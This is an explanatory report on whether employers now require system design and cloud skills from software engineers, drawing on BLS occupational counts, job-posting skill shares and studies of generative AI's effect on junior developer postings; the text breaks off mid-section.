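# System Design and Cloud Skills in Software Engineering Jobs, and What They Mean for Automating Software Work

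## Coding, system design and cloud work: what the terms cover

Software engineering is the work of deciding what a program should do, building it, and keeping it working for its users. Writing code, the instructions a computer carries out, is the part of the job that outsiders know best and the part that AI coding tools took on first. The earliest tools suggested the next few lines of code. Newer ones, called AI agents, can edit files and run commands over many steps without a person directing each step.

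Engineers also decide how the parts of a large system fit together, and many of them run the finished software on computers that their employer rents from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Many people believe that employers now want all of these abilities in one person, and many infer from this that AI will automate only part of the job. Both claims depend on words that people use loosely, and a small, ordinary piece of work is enough to show what those words mean.

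### A payment reminder, from request to running service

An online shop lets its customers pay by invoice within 14 days. Some forget, so the finance manager asks for automatic email reminders. Although the request fits in one sentence, an engineer has several kinds of work to do before the reminders can go out every morning.

She starts by asking colleagues questions about the request. Should a customer who has sent back half the order still get a reminder? After how many emails should a person call instead? She writes no code to get the answers.

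System design, which engineers also call architecture, means deciding how the parts of a software system divide the work, store data, communicate, and handle load and failure. For example, adding the invoice reminder to the program that already handles orders would be quick, but a fault in the reminder might then stop the checkout from working. Making the reminder a separate small program avoids that risk, but engineers then have to keep the two programs in agreement about which invoices are unpaid.

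Handling failures takes the most thought. Suppose the email company's servers stop responding after 9,000 of 20,000 messages. If the program simply starts over, 9,000 people get a second payment reminder. The engineer can have the program record each reminder in a database before sending it, so that a restart skips everyone already recorded. But if the program crashes after recording a reminder and before sending it, that customer never gets one. If the program records reminders after sending them instead, a crash between the two steps means one customer gets two. With an ordinary email service she can't rule out both mistakes, so she has to find out which one the shop minds less.

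Coding is writing, testing and documenting the instructions themselves. Here she writes a function that picks out the overdue invoices, a template for the email, and tests that run the function on made-up orders (paid, refunded, paid an hour ago) to check its results. She also writes notes for whoever changes the program next. The economists Raymond and Dillon (2026) define coding the same way in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. They had a language model read a million job descriptions from LinkedIn profiles, without the job titles, and estimate how much of the work in each was writing, testing and documenting code. They call that share the code intensity of a role.

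The program now needs somewhere to run. Cloud skills are the ability to build and run software on rented computing services such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The engineer picks a service that starts her program at eight each morning and charges only for the seconds it runs. She sets up a small database, lets the program read invoices but not card numbers, and puts the password for the email company in protected storage. She describes much of this setup in a text file, and the cloud provider's software, such as AWS CloudFormation, creates what the file describes. Cloud work therefore overlaps with coding, and a tool that writes code can write these files too, though knowing what belongs in them is harder.

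Operations means releasing software, monitoring it, repairing failures and controlling its cost once people use it. The engineer switches the reminders on for one customer in a hundred, watches for complaints, then switches them on for everyone. She sets an alarm to go off if the number of emails drops to zero. Three months later it goes off because another team has renamed a field in the invoice records. Her program now finds no overdue invoices, but still finishes each morning without an error. She has to trace the cause, repair the program and ask the finance manager whether to send the missing reminders late.

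### How one engineer came to do all of it

For a long time, different people handled these steps. To run a new program, a company bought a machine for it, which could take weeks, and an operations department installed and maintained it. Developers handed their finished code to that department. Managers judged developers by how much they changed and operations staff by how rarely anything broke, so the two groups had reasons to obstruct each other.

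In 2006 Amazon began renting out storage and servers over the internet. A developer could get a server by typing a command and pay for it by the hour. Developers no longer needed a purchase order for each server, which removed one of the practical reasons for having a separate department manage the machines their code ran on.

Many companies also broke up their large programs into microservices, small programs that each handle one feature and exchange messages over a network. In a shop built this way, the catalog, basket, payments and reminders all run separately, usually with their own data. Michael Ayas, Hebig and Leitner (2024), in *The Roles, Responsibilities, and Skills of Engineers*, report that companies hope to make software easier to maintain, deliver features to customers sooner, and scale up both development and operations. Netflix and Spotify were among the early adopters. The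 drawback is that a step that used to happen inside one program becomes a message that can arrive late, twice or never. Every team now faces the kind of question that the reminder raised, which a central architect might once have answered for everybody. Michael Ayas and colleagues also note that companies have struggled to recruit people with the expertise, and that teams that make their own technical decisions can be hard to coordinate.

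DevOps, a contraction of "development" and "operations", is the practice in which the team that builds a service also runs it. Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, summarized the rule in a 2006 interview as "You build it, you run it." In 2009 John Allspaw and Paul Hammond described how developers and operations staff at the photo site Flickr worked together to release new code more than ten times a day. Later that year the Belgian consultant Patrick Debois organized a conference in Ghent, DevOpsDays, that gave the movement its name. A developer who is woken at night when her service fails can fix the fault, and has a strong motive to write code that fails less often. She also has to learn about servers, networks, monitoring and bills.

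All of this happened more than a decade before generative AI could write useful programs, and it did not eliminate specialists. Raymond and Dillon studied 5,425 large firms that use GitHub's enterprise software for managing code. They separated software engineers, who develop product and application code, from systems and infrastructure engineers, who build the technical base on which that code runs. Of these firms, 91 percent employed both. How much of the reminder's path one person handles alone depends a good deal on the employer.

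### Two occupations in the official statistics

The US government has long counted people who design software separately from people who mainly write it. According to the August 2026 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*, software developers "design computer applications or programs". They analyze what users need, design each piece of a system, plan how the pieces will work together, and draw diagrams that programmers can use to write the code. Developers need a strong programming background, but the Bureau says writing code is "not their primary responsibility".

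Computer programmers "write, modify, and test code and scripts", according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers*. They turn developers' designs into instructions that a computer can follow. Under the formal definition in the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*, programmers "work from specifications drawn up by software developers or other individuals". The two jobs overlap, and the Bureau acknowledges that programmers in some businesses take on design.

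The distinction between designing software and writing code is at least 20 years old. In 2000, the Bureau of Labor Statistics included designing software in its definition of an applications software engineer. In 2004, it described software engineers as more concerned with developing algorithms and solving problems "than with actually writing code".

In May 2025 there were about 18 software developers for every programmer, up from about 1.2 in 2000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* lists 530,730 programmers and 639,250 software engineers (applications and systems), whose titles the government later replaced with "software developer". The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) lists 92,230 programmers and 1,687,890 software developers for May 2025. Developers earned an average of $148,100 a year, against $105,170 for programmers.

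With 18 developers for every programmer, the official description of the work is hard to take literally. If developers mostly designed software and passed the designs to programmers, there would be far too few programmers to write the code. Most developers must be writing code themselves, whatever their official primary responsibility. The number of developers therefore includes people who do very different amounts of coding, so it doesn't measure how many jobs are safe from a tool that codes.

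Cloud work fits the categories even worse. The official description of a developer's duties includes maintenance but nothing about rented servers, and the Bureau counts 314,340 network and computer systems administrators as a separate occupation. But Amazon's rented servers and CloudFormation appear alongside programming languages in O*NET's *Hot Technologies*, a Labor Department list of the tools that employers name in advertisements for software developers.

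The number of programmers has fallen, but the size of the decline depends on whether the Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers or households. The counts above come from employers. In the household survey, people describe their own work. FRED's *Employed full time*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives that survey's count of full-time programmers for each year. The employer figure for 2017 comes from a separate Bureau table.

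| Year | Programmers, from employers | Full-time programmers, from households |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 530,730 | 689,000 |
| 2011 | 320,100 | 411,000 |
| 2017 | 247,690 | 423,000 |
| 2025 | 92,230 | 352,000 |

Employers' answers imply a fall of 83 percent in 25 years, and households' answers a fall of 49 percent. Fortune (2025) goes back further, reporting more than 300,000 programming jobs in 1980, a peak above 700,000 during the dot-com boom, and about half that number since. Self-employment cannot explain the gap between the columns, because both exclude self-employed people. Labels probably explain much of it. Someone who writes code all day may call herself a programmer while her employer reports her as a developer. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*, which is also based on household interviews, the ratio is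 only six developers to one programmer. Some of the apparent move from coding to design is therefore likely to be a change of title.

Generative AI cannot have started the decline either. The number of programmers that employers reported had more than halved by May 2017, over five years before ChatGPT. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Software Engineers and Computer Programmers*, a handbook entry with figures for 2008, attributes the losses it expected to better programming languages and tools, users who could write their own programs, and companies sending programming work abroad. It also contains an early version of the argument made here. The Bureau wrote that tools had automated some programming functions, and that programmers had begun to take over duties once performed only by software engineers, such as working out what users need and designing parts of a program.

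The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the two occupations to keep diverging. From 2024 to 2034, it projected a 6 percent fall in the number of programmers, with some of their more skilled tasks shifting to developers, and a 16 percent rise in the number of developers. Its newer projection for developers, covering 2025 to 2035, is a 10 percent rise. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the release that accompanied the newer figures, the Bureau advises readers to look at the direction and relative size of changes more than the exact values. It also explains that it generally adjusts for new technology conservatively, for instance when there is convincing evidence of a lasting shift, so these extrapolations would be slow to reflect a fast change in what AI can do.

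### The two claims

One claim is that employers have widened their requirements, so that software engineers now need system design and cloud skills as well as coding skills. Testing this claim requires comparing current job postings with earlier ones. Attributing the change to AI also requires evidence that requirements grew faster where AI tools arrived. Design was in the official definition by 2000 and the term DevOps existed by 2009, so it is unclear how much of the widening AI could have caused.

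The other claim is that wider requirements limit what AI can automate, because the tools will do the coding and engineers will keep the design and operations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) uses similar reasoning. The agency expected AI to affect mainly the occupations whose core tasks generative AI could most easily replicate "in its current form", as of March 2025. The claim is true only if AI is clearly worse at design and operations than at coding, and the remaining work requires roughly as many people as before. Job postings show which skills employers want, but they aren't evidence for either condition. An employer seeking cloud skills would post the same advertisement whether or not an AI agent could have set up the payment reminder and kept it running.

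## What job postings ask software engineers for

Most of the evidence that employers have widened their requirements consists of skill shares, the percentages of job postings that mention a given skill. For instance, Oxylabs' *The Skills That Survive America's Job Market Turbulence* (2026) reports that nearly 42 percent of US tech postings name at least one major cloud provider. Analysts make several choices when they calculate a skill share, so their results for the same skill can differ by a factor of two or more.

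### From advertisement to percentage

Suppose the shop that sends payment reminders wants to hire a second engineer. It posts the job on its website, pays two job boards to list it, and gives it to a recruitment agency, which rewrites the text and leaves out the shop's name.

Analysts first collect job advertisements with a scraper, a program that visits a list of websites and copies the text of every vacancy it finds. The choice of websites affects the results, because a scraper that reads only employers' own sites misses the jobs that firms fill through agencies.

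An employer with one job to fill may appear in scraped data as four advertisements. The analyst's software merges advertisements with matching titles, employers, places and wording. It will probably catch the copies on job boards but miss a recruitment agency's version, in which case the vacancy counts twice. Analysts also disagree about what counts as one job. IT Jobs Watch, a British site that has published statistics on IT vacancies since 2004, counts unique vacancies over six months (*Our Unique Perspective*). *Software Engineer Skills Companies Want in 2026* (Gnana, 2026) ranks employers by counts that include every location of the same job. The consulting firm Accenture came first with 3,126 of 48,207 postings, a large enough share for its standard wording to move a percentage for the whole profession by several points.

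Next, software has to decide which skills each advertisement mentions. The simplest method is to search for keywords, so if the shop asks for experience with AWS, the software adds one to the count for AWS. But if the shop asks for someone who can keep a growing service fast and reliable, the software records nothing, because the advertisement describes system design without using the term. Chen, Sun and Yuan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Skills*, give a similar example. An advertisement that requires Python and R for data analysis gets three tags, while one that requires "relevant software" for data analysis gets one, though the employer may want just as much. They instead trained a model to match each sentence to the closest of 13,939 skills in a European classification. A model like this can catch skills that an employer only implies, but it can also find skills that the employer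 never had in mind.

Finally, the analyst divides. O*NET uses the standard definition:

skill share = unique postings that mention the skill ÷ all unique postings for the occupation

When analysts calculate the share of job postings that mention a skill, they count postings that require it the same as postings that list it as a bonus. The share also depends on which jobs they include, and this choice can matter more than all the others.

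### How often employers name cloud and design skills

Four recent counts of job postings differ in size, country and period. Oxylabs, which sells web-scraping services, collected about 850,000 US tech postings from January 2025 to March 2026. Gnana analyzed the software engineer postings listed in May 2026 on the job board of InterviewStack, which sells interview preparation; 37 percent were in the United States and 19 percent in India. *Mapping the Evolving AI Tech Stack*, by Draup, which sells labor market data, covers 796,000 US software postings from July 2024 to July 2025. IT Jobs Watch's *Software Engineering Job Trends* (2026) covers 5,427 permanent British vacancies that mentioned software engineering in the six months to 11 April 2026.

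| Percentage of postings that name | AWS | Azure | Kubernetes | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxylabs (all US tech jobs) | 30 | 24 | 14 | not given |
| Gnana (software engineers, worldwide) | 26.5 | 16.1 | 18.6 | 34.8 |
| Draup (US software jobs) | 31 | 21 | 36 | 47 |
| IT Jobs Watch (UK software engineering jobs) | 19.3 | 13.5 | 7.2 | 18.9 |

The figures for AWS are fairly close, between a fifth and a third of postings, but those for Kubernetes, which keeps programs running across many servers, differ by a factor of five.

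The figures vary partly because the sources counted different jobs. Only 38 percent of Oxylabs' postings were for software engineers. The rest included data scientists, managers, and specialists in cloud work and operations. As a result, Excel appears in 15 percent of the postings, slightly more often than Kubernetes, compared with 3 percent in O*NET's figures for software developers alone. The analyst jobs in Oxylabs' sample lower the share of engineering tools and the cloud specialist jobs raise it, so the 42 percent alone doesn't show how many software engineers need to know a cloud provider. Gnana's figure for postings with that job title is 34 percent.

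Differences in tagging account for more of the variation between sources. Python's name is easy to detect and few employers paraphrase it, but its share still ranges from 19 percent in the British figures to 47 percent in Draup's. IT Jobs Watch has lower shares for all four skills, which suggests that British advertisements are shorter or that its software tags more strictly. Comparing skills within one source avoids much of this problem. In the British postings, employers named AWS slightly more often than Python, the most common programming language. In Gnana's, they named AWS about three-quarters as often as Python.

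Draup's figure of 36 percent for Kubernetes looks too high next to its 15 percent for Docker. Engineers generally use Kubernetes to run programs packaged with another tool, Docker, and Gnana found the two in nearly equal numbers of postings, with about seven in ten of the postings that mention Docker also asking for Kubernetes. Draup labels its entry "Kubernetes (orchestration)", so the count may include other tools of that type. Draup also lists React, a library for building web pages, under cloud tools, and adds Python's 47 percent to Java's 40 to claim that the two account for 87 percent of job offers, although one posting can name both. Gnana's data have smaller faults. Gnana merged synonyms, but the salary list still has two entries for large language models, one for each spelling of the abbreviation.

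The share of postings that ask for a skill also depends on how narrowly the skill is defined. In O*NET, which lists Amazon products individually, only 2 percent of postings for software developers name EC2, Amazon's rented servers. IT Jobs Watch puts AWS as a whole at 19.3 percent and EC2 at 0.6 percent. Quoting only the EC2 figures would make cloud skills look rare.

Most of these publishers have something to sell. Gnana's article directs readers to InterviewStack's courses, which cover system design. Even O*NET's percentages come from Lightcast, which sells postings data, so they aren't an independent check on Lightcast's own publications.

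Cloud skills also tend to appear together. In Gnana's data, 26.5 percent of postings name AWS and 18.6 percent name Kubernetes. If employers chose the two independently, about 4.9 percent of postings (0.265 × 0.186) would name both, but 11.2 percent do. Employers therefore ask some engineers for a lot of cloud knowledge, while two-thirds of the postings name no cloud provider. Many of those jobs involve programs that run in a browser, embedded in a machine or on a company's own computers.

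System design is harder to count. The phrase appears in 7.3 percent of Gnana's postings. Among related terms, scalability (a system's ability to cope with growth) appears in 14.5 percent, microservices in 14.0 percent and distributed systems (programs spread over several computers) in 13.2 percent. A posting can contain more than one of these terms, so the proportion with at least one is between 14.5 and 49 percent. Even that range may understate the demand for system design, because employers leave out skills they think the job title implies. For example, only 72 percent of the postings name a programming language, but most of the other jobs presumably involve writing code too.

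Postings that mention design skills advertise higher median pay than those that name cloud tools. Among US postings that state a salary, Gnana found a median base of $140,000 a year, both overall and for postings that name AWS or Kubernetes, which suggests that employers treat AWS as an ordinary requirement. The median was $150,000 for postings that mention system design and $160,000 for those that mention distributed systems. Senior jobs pay more and probably mention design more often, so the gap doesn't measure what the skill itself is worth.

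### Whether the shares are rising

*Is AI the end for Software Engineering?* (Magrini, 2026), a Lightcast article, makes the longest comparison over time. It compares the 20 skills that software engineering postings mentioned most often in 2015 with the current top 20.

Twelve skills are on both lists. Ten have become more common, including communication, which rose from 33 to 42 percent. The other two, both programming languages, have become less common. Eight skills dropped off the list, seven of them particular tools or languages. The additions include AWS, APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange requests), automation, knowledge of AI, and scalability, which is the closest of them to system design.

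Magrini's comparison is the clearest descriptive evidence that requirements have widened, but it is much weaker evidence of the cause. The lists are eleven years apart, and Magrini doesn't report when each new skill appeared, so AWS could have entered the list long before ChatGPT. Westby, Modestino and Cheng have tried to estimate AI's own contribution. It is also suspicious that ten of the twelve skills that stayed on the list gained share. The simplest explanation is that advertisements now list more skills of every kind, or that Lightcast's software has become better at finding them.

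British figures suggest the opposite. IT Jobs Watch publishes the share of permanent vacancies that mention AWS, and AWS's share of those that mention any cloud skill. Dividing the first by the second gives the share of permanent vacancies that mention any cloud skill. In 2022, for example, AWS appeared in 22.41 percent of all vacancies and 46.74 percent of the cloud ones, so 48 percent of vacancies mentioned a cloud skill. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from IT Jobs Watch's *Amazon Web Services (AWS)* (2024), and those for 2025 from its *Amazon Web Services (AWS)* (2025).

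| Six months to | Ads naming AWS | Share naming AWS | Share naming any cloud skill | All permanent ads (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 39,277 | 22.4% | 48% | 175,000 |
| July 2023 | 12,497 | 15.5% | 42% | 81,000 |
| July 2024 | 9,688 | 10.7% | 33% | 90,000 |
| May 2025 | 4,875 | 9.4% | 29% | 52,000 |

Kubernetes followed a similar path at first. Its share fell from 8.46 percent in 2022 to 3.76 percent in 2024 (IT Jobs Watch, *Kubernetes Jobs*, 2024), then recovered slightly to 4.09 percent in the six months to May 2025 (IT Jobs Watch, *Kubernetes Jobs*, 2025).

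IT Jobs Watch's *Azure AI Job Trends* (2026) shows the share for all cloud skills falling from 37.3 percent in the six months to March 2025 to 32.4 percent in the six months to mid-March 2026. The 29 percent that IT Jobs Watch published for May 2025 is probably not comparable with these figures, because IT Jobs Watch seems to have revised its count of all vacancies since then. The periods behind the 37.3 and 29 percent figures end only seven weeks apart and have similar counts of cloud vacancies, about 16,300 and 15,100, but their totals are about 44,000 and 52,000. For AWS alone, IT Jobs Watch's national index gives 6.76 percent. The index is undated, but its total fits early 2026.

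A fall in the share of British job advertisements that name AWS could mean that employers have lost interest in the cloud, or only that the mix of jobs has changed. Suppose there are 100 advertisements, 60 of them for developers. A third of the developer advertisements name AWS, and so do 2 of the other 40, for a total of 22 percent. Then developer advertisements fall by two-thirds, to 20, and the others fall by a quarter, to 30. If each kind still names AWS as often as before, about 8 of the remaining 50 do, or 16 percent, so the share has fallen by more than a quarter.

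*Tech hiring in transition?*, published in 2025 by the National Foundation for Educational Research, a British charity, reported that tech job advertisements in Britain had fallen to half their pre-pandemic number, while those for software developers and programmers were down by two-thirds.

More recently, other kinds of job postings have grown faster than cloud postings. In London, cloud vacancies rose from 5,755 to 8,369 in the year to November 2026, but their share of all vacancies fell from 44.9 to 32.6 percent because the total doubled, according to IT Jobs Watch's *Azure Job Trends in London* (2026). In Yorkshire, 30 more vacancies mentioned AWS than a year earlier, but their share fell from 8.06 to 4.27 percent, according to IT Jobs Watch's *AWS Job Trends in Yorkshire* (2026).

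Some of the added advertisements are unusual. "PhD" rose 376 places in the national index in a year, to nearly 7 percent of vacancies, and a batch of unusual postings is a much more likely cause than a sudden demand for doctorates. Of the 827 advertisements that mention Azure AI, up from 25 a year before, 716 have the title Junior Data Analyst. IT Jobs Watch's *Cloud Computing Job Trends in England* (2026) reports that the phrase "cloud computing" appeared in 427 English vacancies in the six months to February 2025 and in 4,208 a year later. Only 138 of the 4,208 give a salary, and a quarter of those pay less than £27,000, half the corresponding figure a year earlier. The 4,208 vacancies make up more than a fifth of all cloud vacancies in England, so the cloud share for 2026 would probably be lower without them.

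The mix doesn't explain everything. In the UK outside London, vacancies mentioning AWS fell from 3,524 to 2,107 during 2025, according to IT Jobs Watch's *AWS Job Trends in the UK excluding London* (2025), while total vacancies rose by about 12 percent. Among remote and hybrid jobs, mentions of Kubernetes fell by a third in the year to April 2026 while the total grew, according to IT Jobs Watch's *Hybrid/Remote Kubernetes Job Trends* (2026). The category's definition adds to the uncertainty, since IT Jobs Watch counts Microsoft 365, the design program Figma and Anthropic's Claude as cloud services.

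The fairest test would follow software engineering vacancies alone, year by year. Magrini's comparison comes close to that and finds AWS gaining ground since 2015. The British series covers all IT jobs and starts at the peak of a hiring boom, so it is weaker evidence of what employers ask of software engineers. The two don't contradict each other, but the British figures do show that not every employer wants more cloud skills every year.

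### How many openings there are

The number of openings doesn't show what employers ask for in them, though writers often use one as evidence for the other. Rachitsky (2026) reports in *State of the tech job market* that open engineering roles at more than 9,000 tech companies grew by 29 percent in 2024, 15 percent in 2025 and 2.5 percent in the past year. By November 2026 there were fewer open roles than in March. Magrini counts an average of 53,000 software engineer postings a quarter over the past year, fewer than at the peak in 2022, and about 165,000 a quarter for all jobs that require software engineering as a skill.

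Hiring has been weaker than job advertising. US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000, according to figures Rachitsky took from a company that tracks job changes. Since January 2024, engineering openings have risen 44 percent and hires have fallen 17 percent. Rachitsky concludes that good engineers are getting harder to find. That is possible, but the openings are worldwide and the hires are only at US companies, so the two series may not cover the same firms. Companies might also be leaving advertisements up longer, or advertising jobs they are in no hurry to fill.

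Oxylabs reports a sharp rise in hiring activity in the same market. It collected 3.7 times as many listings in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and that quarter accounts for 39 percent of all its listings. Rachitsky's data shows no increase of that size. It is more likely that Oxylabs' scraper covered more websites or caught more of the advertisements on them.

Vacancysoft (2026), a data company that reports jointly with a recruiters' trade association, counted 22.3 percent more IT vacancies in Britain in the second quarter than a year before, and forecast a 20.4 percent rise for the whole of 2026. The advertisement totals implied by IT Jobs Watch's percentages rose by about 70 percent in the year to March. This difference is another reason to suspect that many of IT Jobs Watch's new advertisements are duplicates or are for jobs that Vacancysoft would not count as IT.

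The wider British labor market favored employers. The Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) reported 2.5 unemployed people per vacancy in the middle of 2026 and the fewest vacancies since early 2021. KPMG's (2026) survey of recruitment consultancies found that the supply of candidates rose in March at its fastest pace of the year. Recruiters often attributed this to redundancies and a shortage of jobs.

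### Why a list of requirements can grow when the work has not

Employers ask for more when they have many applicants, because adding a requirement to the advertisement is an easy way to narrow the pool. Modestino and co-authors describe this effect, which they call "upskilling", in a 2016 study that Chen and colleagues summarize. They found that firms raised the education and experience they required during the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Firms did this because workers were plentiful, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the jobs had changed.

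US companies are hiring half as many software engineers as they did at the peak, so more applicants probably compete for each job. AI coding tools have also spread since 2022. Longer lists of requirements could come from either cause, and it's not possible to tell which from the postings alone.

Upskilling can explain only so much, though. It should have raised the share of British postings that ask for cloud skills after 2022, when vacancies became scarce, but the share fell. The change in the mix of jobs may have hidden the effect. Or employers with many applicants may ask for more degrees and years of experience, which Modestino and co-authors measured, without changing the list of tools.

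Employers may also have become better at describing their jobs. Chen and colleagues studied 14 million postings from 2018 to 2022 by companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges. They measured each firm's AI capability by its stock of AI patents, and compared the same firm and occupation over time. When firms gained AI capability, their postings named more of the skills that official classifications list for the occupation, and more skills outside those lists.

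Firms that patent more AI might differ from others in many ways, such as having more ambitious managers. To get around this, the economists relied on how China's patent office assigns applications to examiners, which is more or less by chance. Some examiners are more lenient than others, so a firm that happens to draw lenient ones gets more AI patents without being any better run. The result held up under this method, which assumes that an examiner's leniency affects job postings only through the firm's AI capability. The economists tested that assumption but could not prove it.

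Their explanation is that AI helps firms understand their own requirements. Firms with more AI patents described the same position more consistently from one posting to the next and used fewer vague phrases such as "familiar with". If that is right, skill lists have grown partly because employers are spelling out what the job always involved. In the payment reminders example, the employer would ask for AWS, databases, monitoring and error handling instead of "backend experience", but the engineer would do the same work.

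The study also contains evidence for the opposite view. Firms with more AI patents listed more skills that official classifications left out in 2018 but added in 2022. Employers who list such skills early are probably responding to real changes in the work. Neither result transfers directly to AI coding tools, because the data cover many occupations besides software engineering and end in 2022, and a firm can hold AI patents without giving its engineers an AI assistant.

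Employers given an AI-written draft post more jobs but describe them less informatively, which leads to fewer good matches, according to a 2025 study by Wiles and Horton. The effort of writing an advertisement used to discourage managers from posting jobs they weren't serious about filling and listing skills they didn't need. A language model can produce a full page of plausible skills from a job title alone. If the shop's manager types "software engineer" and accepts the draft, the advertisement may well list Kubernetes, which the reminder program doesn't need because it runs for only a few minutes each morning.

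## Whether AI changed the requirements in postings

Requirements for software jobs grew while AI coding tools were spreading, but hiring also slumped in those years. To estimate how much of the growth AI caused, economists use difference-in-differences. They compare how much requirements changed over the same period in jobs that AI should affect strongly and in similar jobs that it should affect less. If the slump affected both groups equally, its effect cancels out in the comparison.

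Most studies of this kind cover all occupations, but *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) focuses on software developers. It compares junior with senior postings before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Westby and her colleagues expected AI to replace more of the junior work, which tends to be narrower and easier to check.

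### Junior and senior postings

The data come from Lightcast and include about 5.7 million US postings for software developers from January 2019 to March 2025. The main estimates use only the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. A junior posting asks for three years' experience or less, and a senior posting for four or more.

Westby and colleagues counted junior and senior postings for each job title, city region and month, and estimated this equation:

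ln(postings) = α + δ × Junior + θ × (After × Junior) + month effect + city effect + controls + error

Junior equals 1 for junior postings and 0 for senior ones. After equals 1 from November 2022 onwards. The month effect accounts for monthly changes that affected all developer postings, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom, and the city effect accounts for lasting differences between places. The controls cover population, firm size and industry. α is the starting level, and δ measures how much rarer junior postings were to begin with. θ is the change in junior postings after ChatGPT minus the change in senior ones.

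For example, if senior postings fell from 1,000 to 600, the same percentage drop would take junior postings from 500 to 300. If junior postings fell to 258 instead, they would be 14 percent below 300, and θ would be ln(258 ÷ 300), or −0.151.

Westby and colleagues got that value from their simplest version. Across five versions, θ ranges from −0.151 to −0.167, which means junior postings fell 14 to 15 percent relative to senior ones. Senior postings also fell sharply. The sample contains 45,473 postings for October 2022 and 18,923 for October 2023, so the extra loss for juniors was modest in a market that shrank by more than half.

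The main estimates leave out postings that state no experience requirement, and these became more common. Between October 2022 and October 2023, junior postings fell from 20.2 to 14.5 percent of the total, while senior postings rose only from 49.6 to 50.9 percent. Most of the lost share went to postings with no stated requirement, which rose from 30.2 to 34.6 percent. Some employers may have stopped stating how much experience they wanted. To check, Westby and colleagues trained a model to predict the level of these postings from details such as skills, title and salary. The model was right about 74 percent of the time on test data, and the shift away from juniors was just as large when they included its predictions.

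### Whether ChatGPT was the cause

The method relies on the assumption that junior and senior postings would have moved together if ChatGPT had never appeared. They roughly did before November 2022. But a firm that is cutting back may prefer experienced people whatever tools it has, and tech hiring was already well into a slump by then.

Westby and colleagues therefore made the same comparison for all other computing and mathematical jobs. Junior software postings lost 11 to 13 percent more ground than junior postings in those jobs, so a general slump in tech can't easily explain the whole fall. However, the same regression shows a relative fall of about 14 percent for junior postings in the other computing jobs, either because of the slump or because AI also affected jobs such as data science and web development. Together, the two estimates imply a fall of about 25 percent for software,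 well above the main estimate of 14 to 15 percent. Westby and colleagues don't explain the difference, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

They also ran a placebo test, repeating the analysis on mechanical engineers, who have similar education and pay but do more physical work. They expected no effect, and junior postings showed no clear break in November 2022. But the monthly estimates are noisy, and mechanical engineering probably had no hiring boom like the one in software, so the test can't show what happens to junior jobs when a boom ends.

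The pattern across industries only partly fits the AI explanation. The relative fall was about 20 percent in industries that post many software jobs, such as finance and information, but only 4 percent in industries that post a moderate number. It was 23 percent in industries that post very few, such as hotels and restaurants, though that estimate comes from a small sample. The fall was about 20 percent at the largest firms and 13 percent at other firms, a difference Westby and colleagues attribute to large firms being better placed to adopt AI.

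The timing also casts some doubt on AI as the cause. Junior postings fell behind almost immediately, when few employers could have reorganized their teams around a chatbot released weeks earlier. But job advertisements are quick to edit, and managers could have dropped junior vacancies right away because they expected AI to do routine coding.

There is strong evidence that junior postings declined, and AI is a plausible partial cause. Raymond and Dillon found that junior hiring also fell in relative terms in code-intensive roles.

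### More experience for the same job title

Junior postings could become rarer because firms advertise fewer junior titles, or because they ask for more experience under the same titles. The average experience requirement in developer postings rose by about four months, from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 years a year later. Westby and colleagues split this rise between these two causes.

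In a simplified example with two titles, 80 of 100 postings are for a Software Engineer with 4 years' experience and 20 are for a Principal Software Engineer with 10, so the average requirement is 5.2 years. A year later, 75 of 100 are for a Software Engineer, now with 4.5 years, and 25 are for a Principal Software Engineer, still with 10, so the average is 5.875 years.

- Change within titles: keep the old mix and use the new requirements. 0.80 × 4.5 + 0.20 × 10 = 5.6, a rise of 0.4 years.
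- Change in the mix: keep the old requirements and use the new mix. 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 10 = 5.5, a rise of 0.3 years.

These add up to 0.7, slightly more than the actual rise of 0.675, because Software Engineer, the title whose requirement rose, also became less common.

In the real data, the change within titles accounts for 0.35 years and the change in the mix for 0.01. They add up to slightly more than 0.34 because of the same overlap, or rounding. Employers kept advertising for a "Software Engineer" but asked for more experience.

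This is the most direct evidence that requirements for software jobs rose after ChatGPT, at least in years of experience. The rise also sped up around the time ChatGPT was released. Among postings that state a requirement, the senior share went from 70 to 71 percent in the year before October 2022 and reached 78 percent a year later. But these figures have no comparison group, so they can't separate the effect of AI from employers asking for more in a weak job market. An employer who deletes "two years' experience" from an advertisement also raises the average among postings that still state a requirement, without wanting anyone more experienced.

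For the US economy as a whole, changes in the mix of jobs matter much more. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to list the tasks in 9.4 million postings from January 2021 to June 2025 and judge which of them generative AI could speed up substantially. The average posting's exposure to AI fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, 52 percent of the decline came from firms advertising a different mix of jobs, 39.5 percent from changes in the tasks of similar jobs, and the rest from the overlap between the two.

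The results differ partly because the two studies group postings differently. Wang and colleagues treat junior and senior jobs in an occupation as separate categories. If a firm stops advertising for a Software Engineer with two years' experience and asks for five, they would probably count that as a change in its mix of jobs, while Westby and colleagues would count it as a change in requirements within a title. An economy also has far more kinds of job to shift between than a single occupation does. Wang and colleagues don't report software jobs separately or compare exposed firms with unexposed ones, so their figures show how postings changed but not whether AI changed them.

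### Which skills moved

Years of experience say little about system design or cloud skills, since an employer can ask for five years of either or neither. Westby and colleagues also analyzed skills, using an indirect measure. For each of the 100 skills that developer postings name most often, they calculated

junior share = junior postings that name the skill ÷ all postings that name the skill

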